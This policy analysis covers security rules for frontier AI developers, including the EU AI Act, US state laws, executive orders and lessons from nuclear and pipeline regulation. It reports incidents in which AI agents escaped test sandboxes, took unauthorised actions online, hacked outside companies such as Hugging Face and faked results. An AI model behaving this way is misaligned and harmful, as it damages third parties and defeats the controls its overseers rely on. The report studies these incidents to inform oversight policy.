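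Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and stopped some higher-risk training for several weeks. It built a tool that blocks an agent's attempt to escape, ends the task and alerts a person. Before resuming external tests, it asked testers to commit to cutting off internet access by default, verifying the configuration before every test, stating the limits of the exercise as instructions, and monitoring each run as it happens. Anthropic is in effect setting a security baseline for its suppliers, although it can enforce that baseline only by withholding its models.

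Much of this work consisted of measures that organisations have long used, such as separating their networks, giving each user only the access needed and blocking outbound connections that serve no purpose. OpenAI described such measures as "core security fundamentals". Both companies knew about these controls and used some of them elsewhere, but neither had made sure that they covered every place where a powerful model could act. A mandated baseline could close that gap by requiring the same minimum controls everywhere, including at outside testers.

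Such a baseline would probably have helped more with the Irregular cases than with Hugging Face. A mandatory check of internet access before each test would have caught an open connection. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's agents used previously unknown flaws that a routine check of the settings would not have revealed, though a second independent barrier might have stopped or slowed the agents. Government testers have had trouble too. In August the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own tests, for which testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

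All these incidents also expose a weakness in the companies' "if-then" policies. Companies remove safeguards to make their tests accurate, so a model is most dangerous before the company has decided how carefully to guard it. Anthropic also tested for bad behaviour, but it acknowledged in a later assessment of its incidents that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

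### Agents getting out and thieves getting in

RAND's security levels and the SL5 draft are mainly about stopping people from stealing model weights, whereas the 2026 incidents were failures to keep agents inside test and training systems. Anthropic's tests ran on dedicated infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems, so a company could have protected its weights perfectly and still have had the same breaches. The harm fell on companies such as Hugging Face that had no say in how the tests were run, which makes it an externality, like the harm from stolen weights.

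The two problems share some remedies, such as isolation, limits on outbound traffic and live monitoring, but they differ in where those remedies apply. A rule that covers only machines that store weights will miss a tester's sandbox that connects to the model from outside.

OpenAI's case came closer to exposing model weights. On 19 July agents gained administrator access to a research cluster and reached credentials for its cloud services. A human intruder with that access would have been well placed to look for weights. The clean-up was also incomplete at first, because OpenAI had lost track of a copy and so could not secure it. OpenAI recorded on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the model family and locked away the weights, but it later found another checkpoint (a version of the model saved during training) still in light use, which it shut down on 29 July.

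None of the developers reported that anyone had stolen weights during these incidents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* had found no confirmed public case of outright theft, but its evidence stopped in December 2025. Developers have accidentally published other secrets. According to the blog of the company Digital Applied, Anthropic exposed nearly 3,000 unpublished files in March 2026, including drafts about its unreleased Mythos model, and five days later exposed the source code of its programming tool Claude Code. The second leak came from a misconfigured software package. Neither leak reportedly included model weights.

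### What remains unreported

The known cases are probably a small and uneven sample. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic later disclosed a fourth hacking incident. Either Anthropic's July review missed the incident, or it happened after the repairs had begun.

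Ranking developers by the number of breaches they have disclosed would therefore be a mistake. A company that searches 141,006 test runs will find problems that a less thorough competitor misses, and will look worse as a result. The lack of confirmed weight thefts is even weaker evidence of good security. OpenAI took weeks to understand what its agents were doing, even though they crashed a server and set off alarms. A state's spies would try much harder to leave no trace, so a theft could go undetected.

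## What governments now require

A law can set a security baseline directly, by specifying measures that every covered company must take or a result it must achieve. It can also require each company to write, publish and follow its own controls. The difference matters most when a company faithfully follows a weak policy of its own, because it then complies with the second kind of law but may fall short of a baseline set by the first.

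### The European Union's security duty

The EU's AI Act has the widest reach. Its security duty applies to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which are versatile models capable enough to cause harm across the EU. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a computer performs.

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, is reviewing this threshold. The experts who drafted the Act's code on safety and security had assumed that the duties would apply to only 5 to 15 companies, but they warned in a statement published with the Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years. The Commission can also designate smaller models individually, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, CSIS's comparison of nine sets of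 rules for frontier AI.

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, a law firm's copy of the provision, states that a provider must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. This is an outcome-based minimum, but the article does not define "adequate", so a company cannot tell from the wording whether it must stop a criminal gang, a bribed employee or a foreign intelligence service.

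The Act's explanatory notes, called recitals, add some detail. Recital 115, also in Mishcon de Reya's collection, extends the protection across the model's whole life and suggests securing algorithms, servers and datasets as well as weights. Recitals guide how courts and regulators read a law but create no duties of their own.

The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines until a year later. A later law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed other parts of the AI Act in July 2026 but not these duties, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains.

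The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines at 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must show that the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently, and must hear its side before fining it. It can also fine a company for giving misleading information or refusing access to a model. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the EU market.

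### How the EU's Code fills in "adequate"

The AI Act lets companies use an approved code of practice to show that they comply. Independent experts appointed by the Commission spent nine months drafting the Code's chapter on safety and security, with several rounds of comments from companies, civil society and other specialists. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must still meet Article 55 and show how it does so. The Commission takes a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

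A company that signs the Code first writes a "Security Goal" that identifies the attackers its protections are meant to stop. These must include outsiders who do not work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the company should expect given what its models can do. The company then adopts the measures in an appendix to the Code.

| Area | Main measures in the Code |
|---|---|
| General security | Logins with more than one proof of identity, filtering of suspicious email, rules on portable storage, regular software updates |
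| Storing and running unreleased weights | A secure register of every place that holds a copy; encryption in storage and transit; protected hardware for running the model "as appropriate"; restricted access to data centres |
| Access through software | Explicit approval for each person and program, checked at least every six months; security reviews of the software; measures such as limits on output |
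| Insiders, including the models themselves | Background checks, staff training, sandboxes for models, checks for tampering with training data |
| Finding weaknesses and attacks | Simulated attacks, rewards for reporting flaws, integrity tests for staff, monitoring of all networks and devices |

A company may replace most of these measures with others that achieve the same objective. It must explain the change in its report on the model to the Commission's AI Office. It may also introduce the measures in stages as a model becomes more capable. This approach combines prescriptive and outcome-based rules, because a company follows the list by default but can use a better method to meet the objectives.

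The list is less demanding than RAND's higher security levels. Unlike SL3, it does not require two people to approve sensitive access to weights. It mentions limits on output but, unlike SL4, does not require hardware to enforce them. Signatories must describe how far their protections match guidance such as RAND's report but do not have to reach a particular security level.

The Security Goal does not settle which attackers a company must defend against. The Code expressly requires companies to consider insiders, but Anthropic's ASL-3 protections exclude sophisticated insiders and those compromised by a state. Anthropic could argue that it still covers ordinary insiders. The AI Office could reply that a company with a capable model should expect states to try to recruit its insiders. The text supports either reading, so the AI Office will have to decide.

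A model is exempt from the commitment if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. For other models, the security measures apply until the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

The Code addresses several weaknesses that the breaches of 2026 exposed. A register of copies, for example, should prevent lapses like OpenAI's overlooked checkpoint. The Code also requires outside testers to have "appropriate" information security, which is relevant to the open internet connections at Irregular. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the Code in 2025, before any of these breaches. OpenAI's agents escaped from sandboxes, which are on the Code's list of measures, so having a listed measure in place was not enough. The Code does not explicitly require testers to confirm that the internet connection is off,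 the simple check that was missing in Anthropic's case.

Signatories must tell the AI Office about a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning of it. They must also give the office their report on a model by the time they put the model on the market, although the office can allow a short delay. The report describes the Security Goal and every protective measure, and only national security law can justify removing anything from it. Signatories generally update the reports on their most capable models every six months.

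The Code's duty to protect a model begins during development, which avoids the timing problem of the companies' "if-then" policies. But the AI Office normally sees the full report only when the company is about to sell the model, so a company could use a very capable model for its own research for months before then.

### The Commission's first questions

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, who represents AI companies in their dealings with the office. He wrote that the office had been very cooperative until then and now expected companies to have their documents ready. Companies with systemic-risk models got extra questions about Article 55.

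Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, described the security questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers protected their models and physical infrastructure, and how they would prevent people or AI from stealing a model. It also asked how much access outside evaluators received and what companies did with outsiders' security recommendations. Virkkunen did not name the recipients, but said some providers had received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

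Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes these questions as a tool the Commission uses before formal proceedings. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send another request and then impose a fine. It can also evaluate the model or ask the company to take specific measures.

By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their security since, according to a report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). In an open letter, several advocacy groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to be ready to go further, up to fines and removal from the market.

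The questions already have some value because the Commission, unlike the researchers who studied the voluntary commitments, can demand answers in private and punish false ones. It has not yet used a case to show what level of security counts as "adequate".

### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. They apply only if the developer and its affiliates together earned more than $500 million in the previous year. A small company with a powerful model is therefore exempt from the main duties, even though its weights might be just as useful to a thief.

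SB 53 requires each of these companies to write, publish and follow a framework that describes its approach to a list of subjects, including its cybersecurity practices "to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer", whether by insiders or outsiders. The company decides what those practices are, and the law does not set a level of protection.

The company must review its framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It can leave out details that would reveal trade secrets or weaken its security. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a company breaks its own framework or makes a materially misleading statement about following it. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

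This would have improved on the White House commitments of 2023, which carried no legal penalty. But SB 53 lets a company lower its standards as long as it explains why. Such a law can expose changes like Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, but it doesn't prevent them. The penalties may also encourage companies to promise less, because a vague commitment is harder to break.

California normally requires a company to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but the theft of model weights qualifies only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign state copied a model and used it for research, the developer might have no duty under that provision to tell California. The EU's Code calls for developers to report the breach itself.

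New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and the amended law largely follows California's model. It applies to developers above the same revenue and computing thresholds as California's law, and also requires them to publish and follow a framework. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, a shorter deadline than California's. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

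California and New York both rejected stricter versions of their laws. California's governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to CSIS, lawmakers also removed compulsory outside evaluation from both SB 53 and the RAISE Act before they became law. California now requires companies only to disclose whether they use outside evaluators, and New York adopted the same rule.

Illinois kept that requirement. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, became law on 6 July 2026 and also takes effect on 1 January 2027. Nee, a corporate lawyer, summarises it in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* as requiring large frontier developers to adopt safeguards that protect model weights from theft, tampering and unauthorised access.

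Nee seems to describe a fixed minimum, because a company would have to adopt safeguards whatever its own policy contained. CSIS, however, groups the Illinois law with California's and New York's as light-touch laws with a similar structure. If CSIS is right, the safeguards come from each company's own framework, and Illinois differs by requiring someone outside the company to evaluate that framework.

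The three state laws cover many of the same topics as the EU's Code, so a company can prepare for them together. METR (2025) published a safety framework template that marks which passages come from the Code and which from SB 53. A company that meets the Code's more detailed security commitment would probably have most of what it needs for the document California requires.

The state laws may not last in their present form. CSIS reports that an executive order in December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with laws the administration considers onerous. In March 2026 the White House recommended a light federal law that would override many state AI laws. If that law did not keep a duty to protect model weights, there would be little existing federal regulation to replace it.

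### Voluntary agreements in Washington

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model proved able to find large numbers of software flaws. The order directs agencies to design a process through which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before wider release. A separate clause rules out mandatory licensing or approval of new models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models*. Most of the order concerns better defences for government systems and organisations such as rural hospitals.

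The review mainly covers what a model can do to other people's computers. The National Security Agency and two civilian agencies are to build a classified test to decide which models are reviewed. A developer could therefore cooperate fully, learn that its model is dangerous, and still face no federal requirement to protect the weights better. Semafor reported in August that the White House does not plan to publish its framework for assessing these models, so outsiders cannot judge whether the framework covers the developer's own security.

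The Commerce Department also has voluntary testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). Developers sometimes supply versions with reduced safeguards so that testers can look for national security risks. Reducing safeguards makes the assessment more useful but the model more dangerous, as it does in the companies' own tests. The centre has no permanent basis in law, and its director was forced out in 2026 after four days in the job.

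In July the US government was negotiating with AI companies over further voluntary standards for releasing new models. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the standards would include timelines and rules on who could use the models in the United States and abroad.

On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. These measures could help catch the kind of failure in which an on-call employee let a dangerous test continue. But the Accord is voluntary, so a company that ignored it would risk embarrassment but not a fine.

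### Security conditions in defence contracts

Congress took a more direct approach in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025. Section 1513 requires the Defense Department to develop cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI it buys. The standards are to cover weights, source code and other parts of these systems, and address threats such as theft, tampering, insiders and compromised suppliers. The department is supposed to build on its existing security rules for contractors and put the standards into its contracts.

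Section 1513 does not itself list the controls, and a developer has no new duty until they appear in its contract. The department can then set a minimum and refuse to buy from a company that falls short. CSIS and others have recommended using this purchasing power, and the department has strong reasons to care about foreign spies.

Imposing security requirements through defence contracts can miss important developers. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026, after the company refused to relax its limits on autonomous weapons. A developer shut out of defence work has no such contract, although its models may be among those that foreign states most want to steal.

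### Export controls on weights

The federal government has directly restricted the movement of weights only through export law. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued a rule that required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with at least 10^26 operations. The rule did not control weights that a developer had already published for anyone to download, and some exports to companies based in allied countries needed no licence.

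The rule also attached security conditions to approvals for data centres abroad, including some on protecting weights stored there. A licence requirement alone does little to prevent theft, because thieves would ignore it. The conditions would have done more, because operators would have had to secure their facilities to obtain advanced American chips or hold the weights. In May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it, so it is not known how well the conditions would have worked.

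A year later, on 12 June 2026, the same administration used export law again, issuing a directive that, according to CSIS, blocked non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The government lifted this licence requirement in less than three weeks.

The directive is good evidence that an alarmed government can act quickly against a particular company, but much weaker evidence that export law can serve as a security baseline. It restricted the use of two models based on nationality without requiring Anthropic to better protect the servers that held them, and it did not apply to other developers.

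### The United Kingdom

The UK has no law that specifically requires frontier developers to protect model weights. In January 2025 the government published a voluntary code on AI cybersecurity, with 13 principles for developers and the organisations that use their systems. Its AI Security Institute tests advanced models and has recruited technical experts from leading developers. The experts behind the EU's Code praised this hiring but pointed out that the institute has no regulation to enforce.

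### Fixed minimum or the company's own controls

| Rule | Legal force at the end of 2026 | Does it fix a minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Binding, with fines since August 2026 | Yes, but only "adequate" protection |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to comply with the Act | Largely: listed measures or equivalents, with some choice over which attackers to stop |
| California SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | No: the company writes and follows its own controls |
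| New York RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | No: the company writes and follows its own controls |
| Illinois SB 315 | Binding from January 2027 | Probably not: own controls, with compulsory outside evaluation |
| US defence act for 2026, section 1513 | Orders the Defense Department to write standards | Yes, for contractors, once the standards are in their contracts |
| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary for developers | No |
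| White House Accord | Voluntary | No |
| January 2025 export rule | Withdrawn | Yes, for some data centres abroad |
| June 2026 export directive | Lifted | No: it restricted who could use two models |
| UK code on AI cybersecurity | Voluntary | No |

No binding rule on AI developers in general requires a particular RAND security level. A company that protected its weights only against amateurs could satisfy California's requirement to describe its practices if it described them honestly and followed them. The EU would have a much stronger case against such a company, because Article 55 requires adequate protection regardless of what the company has promised.

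Politics helps explain why American states instead require companies to publish and follow a framework. CSIS found that the most burdensome proposals for frontier AI had failed, while modest ones that resembled existing industry practice had become law. Legislatures can impose this requirement without settling the experts' disagreement over SL4, and companies object less because many already have such a document.

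CSIS compared nine frameworks and found security measures in all but one, a transparency framework that Anthropic had offered to lawmakers as a model for legislation. CSIS called the omission surprising given how valuable model weights are. California's legislators added little to what the leading companies were already promising, but they did require large developers to address the protection of weights in their frameworks.

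## How a requirement is worded and how quickly it goes out of date

A duty of "adequate" protection, such as the EU's, gives a security engineer little idea what to build, and a regulator would struggle to prove that a company had fallen short of it. More exact wording helps with both problems, but it can go out of date as models and attackers change.

### Four ways to word the same rule

The RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compared seven American security regimes in sectors ranging from nuclear power to health records. It found prescriptive rules, outcome-based rules, risk-informed rules (which match the protection to the risks a company faces) and many mixtures. Nuclear regulation also includes a threat-based form, in which a company must withstand a described attacker. The table gives an invented example of each form, all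 aimed at stopping a thief from copying model weights in bulk.

| Form | Example of a rule | What an inspector looks at |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | Hardware must cap total outbound traffic from servers that hold weights at 100 megabits per second | The device, its settings and a test transfer |
| Outcome-based | The company must be able to detect and stop any copying of weights before a complete copy gets out | The company's security plan and its evidence that the plan works |
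| Risk-informed | The company must assess how likely the theft of each model is and how much harm it would do, and protect the model accordingly | The assessment, and whether the protections match it |
| Threat-based | The company must protect its weights against ten experienced attackers with $1 million and several months | The plan, and the result of a mock attack by a similar team |

Under the prescriptive rule, the company installs the cap and keeps a record of its settings. Two inspectors should reach the same verdict, and the company knows that verdict in advance. A security manager told Mitch and colleagues that the detailed American rules for protecting classified information were easier to understand and follow for this reason. But the rule covers only the route its author had in mind. A thief could carry the weights out on a drive, or take them from a forgotten copy on an unlisted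 server, while the company remained compliant.

The company has much more to do under the outcome-based rule. It has to find every copy of the weights and every way they could be taken, estimate how quickly its staff would notice a theft, and choose controls to match. This lets a company fit its protections to its own site. Mitch and colleagues give the example of a university building that holds dangerous chemicals, where controlling access to the building makes more sense than fencing an open campus. The weakness is that an inspector must judge whether a plan is good enough, and competent inspectors may disagree.

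A risk-informed rule, like the "if-then" policies, lets a company spend most on protecting its most dangerous models. The inspector reviews the company's risk estimates and checks that the protections are proportionate to them. But the company has a reason to keep the estimates low, because higher ones cost it money and much of the harm from a theft would fall on others. There are also hardly any public cases of stolen frontier weights that an inspector could use to calculate the likelihood of theft and correct a low estimate.

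A threat-based rule is an outcome-based rule that specifies which attackers the protections must stop, a choice the EU's Code leaves partly to each company. An inspector can test the protections by hiring people to attempt a theft, but a failed attempt shows only that one team did not find a way in. Mock attacks also become impractical at SL5, the top of RAND's scale. A regulator could afford ten attackers for several months, but hardly the thousand people and $1 billion of an SL5 attack, so inspectors at that level would have to rely mainly on judging the design. If the rule describes the attacker incorrectly, every plan based on it will contain the same error.

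### Why a fixed number ages

How much protection the 100-megabit cap gives depends on the size of the weights file. The time a thief needs to copy the file is the number of parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) multiplied by the bits used to store each one, divided by the speed of the link.

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Sending that file out at 100 million bits per second takes about 44 hours. If engineers store the same parameters at 4 bits each, the file shrinks to half a terabyte and the transfer takes about 11 hours. The company still complies with the same rule, but its security team has a quarter of the time to notice the transfer.

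Developers have a commercial reason to compress models this way, since smaller models are cheaper to run, although compression usually reduces their quality. A thief may therefore find a compressed copy already made. To restore the 44-hour transfer time, the regulator would have to lower the cap to 25 megabits per second, perhaps just when the company has more customers and wants to send out more data. Under RAND's stricter example of one megabyte per second, the same compression would cut the transfer time from 23 days to about six.

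The error can also go in the other direction, because growth in model size could undo the effect of compression. A model with four trillion parameters at 4 bits each is again a 2-terabyte file. A regulator that fixes the speed of the link cannot know which trend will have the larger effect.

Setting a minimum time instead of a maximum speed would help. If the rule required that a complete copy take at least 44 hours to leave, the company would have to lower its own speed cap whenever it began storing a smaller version. The number of hours can also become outdated. The delay helps only if somebody notices the theft within that time, and OpenAI took more than three weeks after the network alarm of 27 June to discover that its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face.

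The form of a rule determines who has to notice when circumstances change. If a rule sets a speed limit, the regulator has to notice and then amend it. If it requires an outcome instead, that responsibility falls mostly on the company, which is the first to know when it has compressed a model. The regulator still has some upkeep to do, because the guidance that explains outcome-based rules can go out of date, as it did for American chemical plants.

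### How nuclear regulators describe the attacker

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants, has had a threat-based rule since 1979. Its "design basis threat" sets how severe an attack a plant's guards must be able to repel, including the number of attackers and their training, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*. The NRC has one design basis threat for sabotage that would release radiation and another for the theft of nuclear material. AI developers would probably also need two, because a spy trying to copy model weights behaves differently from a saboteur trying to corrupt them.

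Each plant decides how to defend itself against the described attacker and sets this out in plans for security, emergencies and guard training. The NRC reviews and approves the plans, and stages mock attacks to test the guards.

The public rule is deliberately general, and the details are in separate "adversary characteristics documents". NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2005) explains that these documents contain classified and other protected information. This arrangement could suit AI security well, because the government could use secret intelligence to set the requirement without telling attackers how strong they would need to be. Some of the developer's staff would need clearance to read the requirement. But outsiders cannot judge whether the secret description is strict enough or whether the regulator has softened it to save the industry money.

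The NRC, rather than the plants, keeps the description current. Its staff assess reported threats, send advisories to plants and produce an annual review of the threat environment, according to NRC's *Threat Assessment*. Congress can also step in, as it did in 2005 when it gave the NRC 12 factors to consider, including attacks by several coordinated teams, help from plant employees, and cyberattacks.

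Even with a standing staff for the purpose, the NRC was slow to change its formal rule. On 29 April 2003, about 19 months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it ordered plants to prepare for a stronger attacker. It proposed a permanent rule in November 2005 and published the final version, NRC (2007), in March 2007, five and a half years after the attacks. The 2003 orders bound the plants in the meantime. An AI regulator would need a similar power to issue binding orders before completing the formal procedure.

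American nuclear law also limits what a private company must withstand. A separate NRC regulation excuses plants from designing protections specifically against attacks by an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or anyone else. When the NRC completed the 2007 rule, it left active defence against air attacks to the military and other federal agencies.

AI developers could not simply copy this division of labour. Foreign governments are the most important attackers at SL4 and SL5, so excusing companies from defending against them would remove the main reason for having those levels. An air force also cannot stop an intruder who gets in through a supplier's software update, so the government would have to help in other ways, such as providing warnings from its intelligence agencies and helping to vet staff.

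A design basis threat for AI would therefore need to specify which threats the company must defend against and which are the state's responsibility. The line could plausibly fall between SL4 and SL5. Leading states routinely mount the kind of operation SL4 is meant to stop, so a developer should expect to face one, but reaching SL5 would probably require government help.

### How the pipeline rules changed in a year

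In May 2021 a ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, in which criminals locked the company's computers and demanded payment, led to petrol shortages in parts of the United States. Until then the federal government had not regulated pipeline cybersecurity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pipeline Cybersecurity* (2022). The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had relied on companies to follow its guidelines voluntarily.

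TSA's first directive, issued on 27 May 2021, required critical pipeline companies to name a cybersecurity coordinator, report incidents and compare their defences with the guidelines. A second directive, issued on 19 July, was much more prescriptive. It required specific measures against ransomware and other known threats, a recovery plan, and a review of how each company's systems fitted together.

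The industry objected that TSA had consulted it too little and had not allowed for differences between companies. Some measures did not suit the equipment. According to the security company Dragos, for example, much of the control equipment built into pipelines could not easily support multi-factor authentication (a login that needs a second proof of identity). TSA had also classed the directive as sensitive, which limited how operators could share it with their contractors and suppliers.

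Companies could ask TSA to approve alternatives, and they made more than 380 such requests. The directives applied to only 100 facilities, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *TSA Revises Cybersecurity Requirements for "Critical" Pipelines and LNG Facilities* (2022), which works out to nearly four requests per facility. A rule with so many requests for exceptions loses much of the simplicity that justifies prescriptive wording. However, TSA said that no company had reported a disruption caused by the directive. The industry's fears may have been exaggerated, or the alternatives may have prevented disruptions.

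TSA relaxed some requirements in December 2021 and rewrote the second directive on 21 July 2022, almost exactly a year after issuing it. TSA (2022) explained that every company was different, that the threat had evolved since the attack, and that a performance-based rule would let the industry adopt new technology. The new version set four outcomes:

- The systems that run the pipeline can keep operating safely if an intruder gets into the office network, and vice versa.
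- Unauthorised people cannot get into critical systems.
- The company continuously monitors those systems and detects threats to them.
- It installs security updates in good time, according to the risk.

Each company had to write a plan describing the measures it would use, get TSA's approval, carry the plan out, and regularly test and audit its defences. The flexibility largely ended once TSA had approved the plan, because the company then had to follow specific measures, as it would under a prescriptive rule, though these were fitted to its own equipment.

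This moved much of the difficulty from the companies to the regulator. An expert has to write a checklist only once, but under an outcome-based rule an expert has to judge every company's plan. The Congressional Research Service noted that some industry analysts doubted whether TSA had enough qualified staff. Few companies train frontier models, so an AI regulator would have far fewer plans to read, but it would have to compete with those companies for people able to assess the plans.

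The pipeline rules are an imperfect argument against prescriptive rules for AI. TSA's original measures failed mainly because they did not fit varied and often old equipment. Mitch and colleagues found that prescriptive rules can work well when companies have similar systems, and frontier developers all keep their weights in data centres full of specialised chips. A fixed rule might fit these developers better at first than it fitted pipelines, but go out of date faster because their technology changes so quickly.

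### Checklists and vague duties

The usual objection to prescriptive rules is that they lead people to focus on the checklist instead of security. A security expert told Mitch and colleagues that organisations under rigid rules may treat compliance as a "check-the-box" exercise and assume that completing it makes them secure. This is especially dangerous for model weights, since a thief needs only one unguarded route. OpenAI's sandboxes would have satisfied an item on almost any checklist, but its agents still escaped from them.

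Defenders of prescriptive rules reply that flexible rules also let companies spend too little on security. A company required to provide "adequate" security can decide that its present security is adequate, and it will be inclined to do so when better protection would delay a product. Mitch and colleagues therefore consider it critical that the regulator review and approve the plans that companies write under flexible rules.

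Vague duties are also harder to enforce after something has gone wrong. Suppose a thief copies a model's weights over an uncapped link. Under the prescriptive rule, the regulator only has to show that the cap was missing. Under the outcome-based rule, the theft is strong evidence of failure. But if the duty is only to provide "adequate" protection, the company can call experts to testify that its defences were reasonable for the time. It would easily find them, since experts disagree about the higher security levels. A company that expects to win such an argument has less reason to fear a fine.

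Each side is right about some measures. A regulator could prescribe the controls for SL1 and SL2 with little risk of imposing the wrong ones, because they are largely uncontroversial. For SL4 and SL5, a rule that describes the attacker to defend against and requires an approved plan would leave more room to correct mistakes. A regulator can also make a prescriptive rule more flexible by accepting substitutes that achieve the same objective, as the EU's Code and the payment card industry's standard do.

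The argument for this mixture rests more on reasoning than on measured results. Mitch and colleagues could not establish which approach produces the best security, because there is little public data on how well companies under each approach are protected. In the pipeline case, the industry's complaints and TSA's reasons are on record, but the effect of the rewrite on break-ins is not.

### Rules based on lasting practice

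A specific rule can stay current for longer if it requires measures that have already lasted. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, argued for this approach after the breaches of 2026. In September, Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly (2026) wrote in *EFF to Lawmakers* that longstanding practices such as stronger sandboxing and monitoring could have prevented or limited the Hugging Face breach. They urged lawmakers to focus on risks the incidents had demonstrated, and to close gaps in existing law so that AI companies could not take unreasonable risks with the public's security.

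The group returned to the subject in November. McKinney and Python (2026), in *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework*, noted that the victims also included the Australian healthcare system's website. They said developers discovered most of the incidents long afterwards because monitoring during tests was inadequate.

The developers' own accounts of the breaches support much of this argument, since the missing controls were mostly old ones. Separating networks and monitoring them for intruders would have been good advice twenty years ago and will probably still be good advice in ten years. A legislature can therefore take three years to pass a law requiring such measures without them becoming obsolete before it takes effect.

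Yet even an old practice can be questioned. Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports that in August, AI developers and cybersecurity firms were debating whether to connect their test sandboxes to the internet. Technology firms had isolated sandboxes for a generation to keep dangerous software from causing damage outside them. Some testers now want to see what models can do in the real world, which a sealed environment may not reveal.

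A law that banned internet access in every test would stop those experiments, including any that could be made safe. If the law only required companies to avoid unreasonable risk, it would permit the experiments but would again be too vague. A workable compromise might require a named person to approve each connection, a filter to limit what the model can reach online, and someone to watch the test as it runs. These duties are specific enough to inspect and apply whether or not sandboxes stay offline.

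The Electronic Frontier Foundation's argument is about agents escaping from tests, and it applies less to states trying to break into developers' systems. Governments have long protected their own secrets with isolated networks and vetted staff. A frontier developer has to protect its weights from the same spies while millions of customers use the model every day, and nobody has decades of experience doing that.

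## How fast rules are revised and how fast threats grow

Attackers can make a rule obsolete even if the technology it covers stays the same. Whether a baseline keeps up depends on how quickly attackers improve and how long the rule takes to revise. The best public measurements of attackers' progress concern AI models that hack on their own, and many come from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

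### The length of hacking tasks that models complete

AISI gives models self-contained hacking tasks, such as exploiting a flaw in a website or working out how a program functions without its source code. To determine how long each task would take a human expert, AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then uses a model's successes and failures to calculate the model's time horizon, the length of task it would complete 80% of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. AISI fits an exponential curve to the best models' time horizons over time to find how long the horizon takes to double.

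In November 2025, AISI estimated that autonomous AI cyber capability was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. With any single model left out, the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether they marked a new, faster trend or a one-off jump.

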